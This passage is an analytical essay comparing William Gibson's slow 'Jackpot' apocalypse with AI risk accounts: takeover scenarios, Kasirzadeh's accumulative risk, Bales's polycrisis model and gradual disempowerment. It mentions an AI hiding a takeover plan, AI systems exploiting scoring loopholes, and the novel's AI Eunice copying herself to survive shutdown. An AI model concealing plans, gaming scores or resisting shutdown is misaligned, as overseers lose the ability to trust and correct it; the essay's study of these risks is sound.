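The philosopher Karin Kuhlemann gives the best defence of Gibson's claim that people neglect dangers of this kind. In a 2019 paper she divided global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks belong neatly to a scientific field, arrive suddenly and usually involve impressive technology. Unsexy risks are messy and build up gradually from ordinary behaviour. People get used to each small change, so what they accept as normal keeps getting worse. Her main example is overpopulation, which fits Netherton's remark that the Jackpot had to do with how many people there were.

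Kuhlemann's work has reached some of the people it criticises. Cooke included her distinction between kinds of risk in a guide for effective altruists and forecasters, whom he accuses of thinking about risk in narrow and idiosyncratic ways. Kuhlemann offers a classification and an explanation for it, but she doesn't measure how much attention each kind of risk receives.

Current spending is evidence against a simple version of the claim, because it shows that people can notice a slow danger and spend heavily on it. Governments and businesses now invest more than a trillion dollars a year in dealing with climate change, while NASA spends at most a few hundred million dollars a year on the danger of an asteroid strike, which would be sudden. Stopping climate change is a much bigger job, though, and a trillion dollars a year may still be far too little.

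Gibson's own example of the ozone layer fits his argument even less well. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals responsible, and a United Nations panel reported in 2023 that the layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040. That problem had one main cause, few manufacturers, and workable substitutes. A Jackpot would have none of these advantages. People may cope quite well with slow dangers but badly with those that have many entangled causes, in which case Gibson is wrong to blame slowness.

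Sudden dangers don't reliably produce a quick response either. Potter recalls that Canada's chief public health officer described the risk of a coronavirus outbreak as low on 23 January 2020, and that the cabinet didn't discuss the virus until four days later. Everybody already had a mental picture of a pandemic, but he thinks officials struggled to pick out the real warning from all the others.

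Gibson himself was less certain in 2014 about how people would respond to a slow apocalypse. He told Gizmodo that they could decide that such vast changes were beyond anyone's control, or they could reason that it wasn't going to happen tomorrow and there was still time to "get our shit together".

*Agency* also contains a rival explanation. In a passage Farrell quotes, Lowbeer says that the oligarchs "welcomed the jackpot, the chaos it brought". If she is right, the people with the most power to prevent the jackpot understood it well enough and expected to gain from it, so better stories about the apocalypse would help confused people but would not stop those who profit.

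### Fiction as evidence

A novel can't show that any of this will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the general point in a 2007 essay on generalizing from fictional evidence. He was tired of people answering arguments about AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. An author invents every event in a story, so the story is not even a biased sample of real events. Yudkowsky thought that vivid fiction distorts judgement even when nobody believes it, because people wrongly start from the story and adjust from there.

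Exact numbers in the Jackpot, such as forty years and 80 per cent, can easily be mistaken for findings, but another novelist can invent a quite different future from the same warming planet. In Neal Stephenson's *Termination Shock* (2021), a Texan billionaire builds a gigantic gun that fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet. Naked Capitalism's *The Ironies of Neal Stephenson* (2023) prefers Netherton's explanation of the Jackpot to the scene in which the billionaire shows off his gun. That preference is sensible, but it isn't evidence about whether one machine could fix the climate.

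Gibson would accept most of this. He told Gizmodo that he had distrusted prediction since he was eleven, when he read old magazines and saw that Heinlein's timeline of the future was already wrong. The Rumpus quotes him as saying that he generates scenarios. Z. Irene Ying, reviewing *The Peripheral* for Strange Horizons, still took it as a warning and a call to action, though a warning can be worth hearing even if the event is unlikely.

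Professional futurists defend scenarios on similar grounds. In the Plutopia podcast interview *Jamais Cascio*, Cascio calls them "epiphany engines", meant to jolt people into seeing the world differently. Gibson belonged for years to Global Business Network, a consultancy he thought honest because it wouldn't tell clients what was going to happen. Instead, it gave them about fifteen scenarios, so that when something did happen they could turn to the three that came closest.

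That defence works better for a set of fifteen scenarios than for a single one. Readers who know only sudden apocalypses can learn from the Jackpot that slow collapse is another possibility to investigate. But someone who already sees the Jackpot in every news story has only replaced one picture of collapse with another, and would learn more from a scenario in which harvests fail and people cope.

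## How the Jackpot compares with AI takeover and gradual AI harm

Netherton's list of causes does not include AI. But researchers who study AI have described similar slow catastrophes, usually because they think their field pays too much attention to a single dramatic event in which an AI system seizes control.

### The takeover scenario

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which challenges the case for expecting a takeover, breaks it into four steps. In plain terms, they are:

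1. People find it hard to give highly capable AI systems useful goals without also making power valuable to them.
2. Some of the systems that end up with the wrong goals seek power over humans.
3. They gain so much of it that humanity loses control of its future.
4. This is an existential catastrophe, because the systems kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless.

The early steps rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as money, computers and staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to get rid of people even without any hostility towards them, because they might switch it off and it could turn their bodies into paperclips.

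*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that a takeover doesn't follow just because power would be useful to an AI. Anyone who expects a takeover must also show that the AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

| | The Jackpot | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | The climate and eight or ten others | One AI system, or several acting together |
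| Adversary | None | The AI, which resists attempts to stop it |
| Speed | Forty years of deaths after a long build-up | Hours to a few years in most versions |
| Turning point | None that people could agree on | The moment when nobody can switch the AI off |
| Prevention | Many separate repairs to farming, medicine, energy and government | AI with safe goals, reliable controls, or a decision not to build it |

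The biggest practical difference is that an AI takeover involves an adversary. A hostile AI could search for any gap in human defences, so a defence that stopped nine attempts out of ten might still fail. Droughts and epidemics don't seek out gaps, so partial measures work against a Jackpot. Halving the number of epidemics would save many lives even if harvests kept failing.

The turning point may be less visible than the table suggests. An AI that planned a takeover would have good reason to hide its plan, so people might pass the point of no return without noticing.

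### Kasirzadeh: many small harms and a trigger

Three accounts of AI catastrophe resemble the Jackpot more closely. None appears to cite Gibson, though the two later ones cite the earliest, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. She takes her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She names Donella Meadows as one of the field's main figures, and Meadows's forecast of slow collapse appeared four decades before *The Peripheral*.

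In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the takeover scenario the *decisive* hypothesis because the catastrophe comes through an abrupt, large-scale event. She quotes Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event rather than "any combination of events that is bad in ...". By that definition, the Jackpot would not be a catastrophe, however many people it killed.

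Her alternative is the *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms build up and interact, weakening society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She draws the harm as a zigzag that climbs over time, because people partly recover from each shock. Potter's definition of decline describes the same pattern.

Her worked example, "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival economic blocs with separate technology. Hackers use household devices, such as refrigerators, to attack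 power grids. People struggle to tell genuine documents from fakes, and they censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Failures in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

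Kasirzadeh's scenario builds up like the Jackpot but ends differently. Netherton denies that any one event began the dying, whereas a historian could date Kasirzadeh's collapse to the hour of the blackout. In that respect it is closer to the television version of the Jackpot, which also starts with blackouts. The scenario also hardly involves nature, and includes nothing like the Jackpot's loss of honeybees.

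Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker one to think it would be permanent, because most economies were growing again within a year or two. She recognises that the hypothesis needs support from computer simulations.

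She also thinks the two kinds of risk need different institutions. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, governments would monitor advanced AI centrally, much as they try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that watch separate sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Such a network would also suit a Jackpot if it covered crops and antibiotics.

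### Bales: when harms weaken the response

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how AI harms could make one another worse. He compares his approach to NASA's when it studies how a space mission might fail, which doesn't require anyone to believe that it will. His model has three claims:

- **HARMS:** AI does harm in several distinct ways.
- **INTERACTION:** Together, these harms are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
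- **CATASTROPHE:** The combined harm causes an existential catastrophe or amounts to one.

The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Some have already happened on a small scale. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That is a serious nuisance but far from a catastrophe, so a catastrophe would have to come mostly from interactions between the harms, as it does in the Jackpot.

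Bales's main mechanism is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people in gated communities with private doctors may not notice the damage or have much reason to repair it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

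Some invented numbers illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose that cyberattacks and engineered diseases would each do 100 units of damage a year if nobody responded, but a competent government prevents 90 per cent of it, leaving 10 units each. Disinformation does only 5 units of damage directly, so the three harms taken separately add up to 25. Now suppose that disinformation also makes the government less competent, so that it prevents only 60 per cent of the damage from the other two. They then do 40 units each, bringing the total to 85. Disinformation accounts for 65 of those units, though it seemed the smallest problem when the harms were taken separately.

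Bales accepts that one harm could also reduce others, since a dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI. He leaves such cases aside because he wants to understand the worst outcomes, so his model describes how a catastrophe could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

He describes three routes from the combined harms to an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. Competition could push people to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow or badly chosen targets, such as economic growth above all else. Or AI systems could seize power. The first route would produce a society much like the klept's London, though most people might still be alive.

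AI drives all the harms in this model, whereas the Jackpot's causes are partly independent of one another. If AI progress stopped, most of the harms Bales describes would stop growing. A catastrophe with a common driver is in one sense easier to prevent, because governments can regulate the driver. But it can also move much faster than one that depends on soil and weather.

Bales starts by assuming that power remains spread among many people and institutions, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that AI agents neither have insatiable goals nor pursue innocuous goals through radically unexpected strategies. He drops these assumptions when he considers how a catastrophe might unfold. He adds that a period in which they hold could be worth preparing for even if it were short.

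The period of gradual harm might well be short. If AI speeds up its own development, change could come faster than people can keep up with. AI systems also exploit loopholes in how people score their work, sometimes in ways their developers never expected, which is a mild form of the behaviour that Bales rules out. If much more powerful agents do the same, slow interactions between harms may have less time to matter before something sudden happens.

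### Gradual disempowerment: when institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without a hostile AI or a collapse. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also, less visibly, because these systems can't run without people.

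Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and their spending gives companies a reason to make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep enough people willing to obey. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If a culture's practices destroy the people who follow them, eventually nobody is left to pass the culture on.

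AI could remove this dependence. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage over competitors that don't, and a government that automates its army no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. This can happen without anyone intending it. The systems also affect one another, so fixing a problem in one can cause a problem in another. For example, state support for people who have lost their jobs would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

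Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. This could lead to extinction but doesn't have to.

Their co-author David Duvenaud summarized the central idea to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects a long comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments, until the machine economy grows so large that land or power becomes scarce. Someone might then regard a family's acre of land as criminally decadent, since the same resources could run millions of digital minds. He estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100, which is very high for an argument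 that he admits has fuzzy parts.

Gradual disempowerment makes people unnecessary, whereas the Jackpot makes them scarce, which can help survivors. After the Black Death, English labourers could demand higher wages because employers were short of workers. Four-fifths of humanity dies in the Jackpot, yet the remaining workers don't have strong bargaining power against the klept. Gibson doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason, suggested by Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that London's machines do so much of the work.

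One version of gradual AI harm resembles the Jackpot but would leave no survivors and take perhaps half as long. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and then die out through pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

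### Does it reduce to older worries?

Tom Davidson makes the main case against treating gradual disempowerment as a separate danger in his blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing scenarios either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in charge.

Davidson argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. They can use AI to invest it, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Most people might still lose badly. But he can't see how competition would disempower the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, since they could coordinate and would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that the older dangers are about ten times more likely to come true than aligned AI is to leave everyone powerless. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

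Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that much depends on the meaning of "aligned". If it means that an AI does roughly what its developer wants, he thinks people could still lose control. Owners need a state that protects their property, and formal power can become empty, as it has for Britain's King. The tax authority still collects money in his name, but he has almost no say in how the government uses it. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, which looks more like a takeover.

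One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler could accept a century of wealth in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals might have to make similar bargains to keep up. Davidson found the argument more convincing after trying to improve it, at least for AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He still thought it less worrying than a takeover or a human coup.

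He is probably right that the argument is weakest when it covers every person. This matters less for the comparison with Gibson, because gradual disempowerment that stops with a few people owning everything is closer to the Jackpot.

Three papers from 2026 support parts of both positions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that severe risks to society may remain even if AI is perfectly aligned to a fixed target, which favours Kulveit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentrated power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that a convincing account must explain why people can't correct the problem. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use AI in practice, lends some support to Davidson's further point that handing decisions to a good AI might be wise, because it treats deference as disempowering only when it distorts people's beliefs, values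 or actions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts, feedback loops only make things worse and the public hardly fights back. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to restrict the use of AI. Jedlička expects similar conflicts to slow, redirect or split the spread of AI, with different results in America, Europe and China. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but think AI surveillance and automated forces could suppress it.

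Jedlička's criticism also applies to the Jackpot. Netherton's explanation to Flynne includes no uprising, although it is hard to believe that billions of people would starve without rebelling. Resistance might not save them, and a civil war could easily make a famine worse.

### When decline makes a takeover easier

A slow decline and a takeover could also happen together. Bales gives two reasons why AI systems could seize power more easily in a society already in polycrisis. First, the systems might already control a great deal, because people had handed decisions to them or because a few powerful actors relied on them. He mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power in those parts was concentrated, so a single strike could capture much of it. Second, a weakened society would be slower to notice the danger, agree on a plan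 and carry it out. An AI could therefore succeed with less ability, and it would need less tolerance for risk to try.

Bales's polycrisis comes from AI, but the reasoning also applies to droughts and epidemics. A government that is losing officials to disease and can't feed its cities might give an AI system emergency control of food, electricity and policing, and voters might well be grateful. A severe collapse could instead protect people from AI by destroying the chip factories and power stations AI needs. In Gibson's Jackpot, however, science speeds up, so AI could keep improving while the institutions meant to control it collapsed.

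### Eunice

*Agency* has an AI that fits none of these accounts. A San Francisco company hires Verity to test Eunice, a digital assistant built on military software. Eunice turns out to be far more capable than the company expected. She raises money, recruits helpers and distributes parts of herself so that she can survive a shutdown. This would alarm anyone worried about a takeover, but Eunice uses her power to help people prevent a nuclear war.

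In the takeover scenario AI is the enemy, and in the three gradual accounts it drives the damage. In *Agency* it is closer to a remedy. The Jackpot has no single cause that people could remove, so an intelligence able to work on many problems at once would be unusually useful against it. Eunice, the novel's AI, is benevolent because Gibson wrote her that way, so the novel doesn't show how to build an AI like her.

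Even a benevolent AI might take control away from people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that it could be rational for a single AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare to leave people with formal authority and no real influence, so gradual disempowerment doesn't require competition between many systems. The paper compares this to Alexis de Tocqueville's warning about a mild, attentive government that keeps its citizens in "perpetual childhood". Verity's world could escape both the nuclear war and the Jackpot and still end up in Eunice's care, much as Flynne's town ends up in Lowbeer's.
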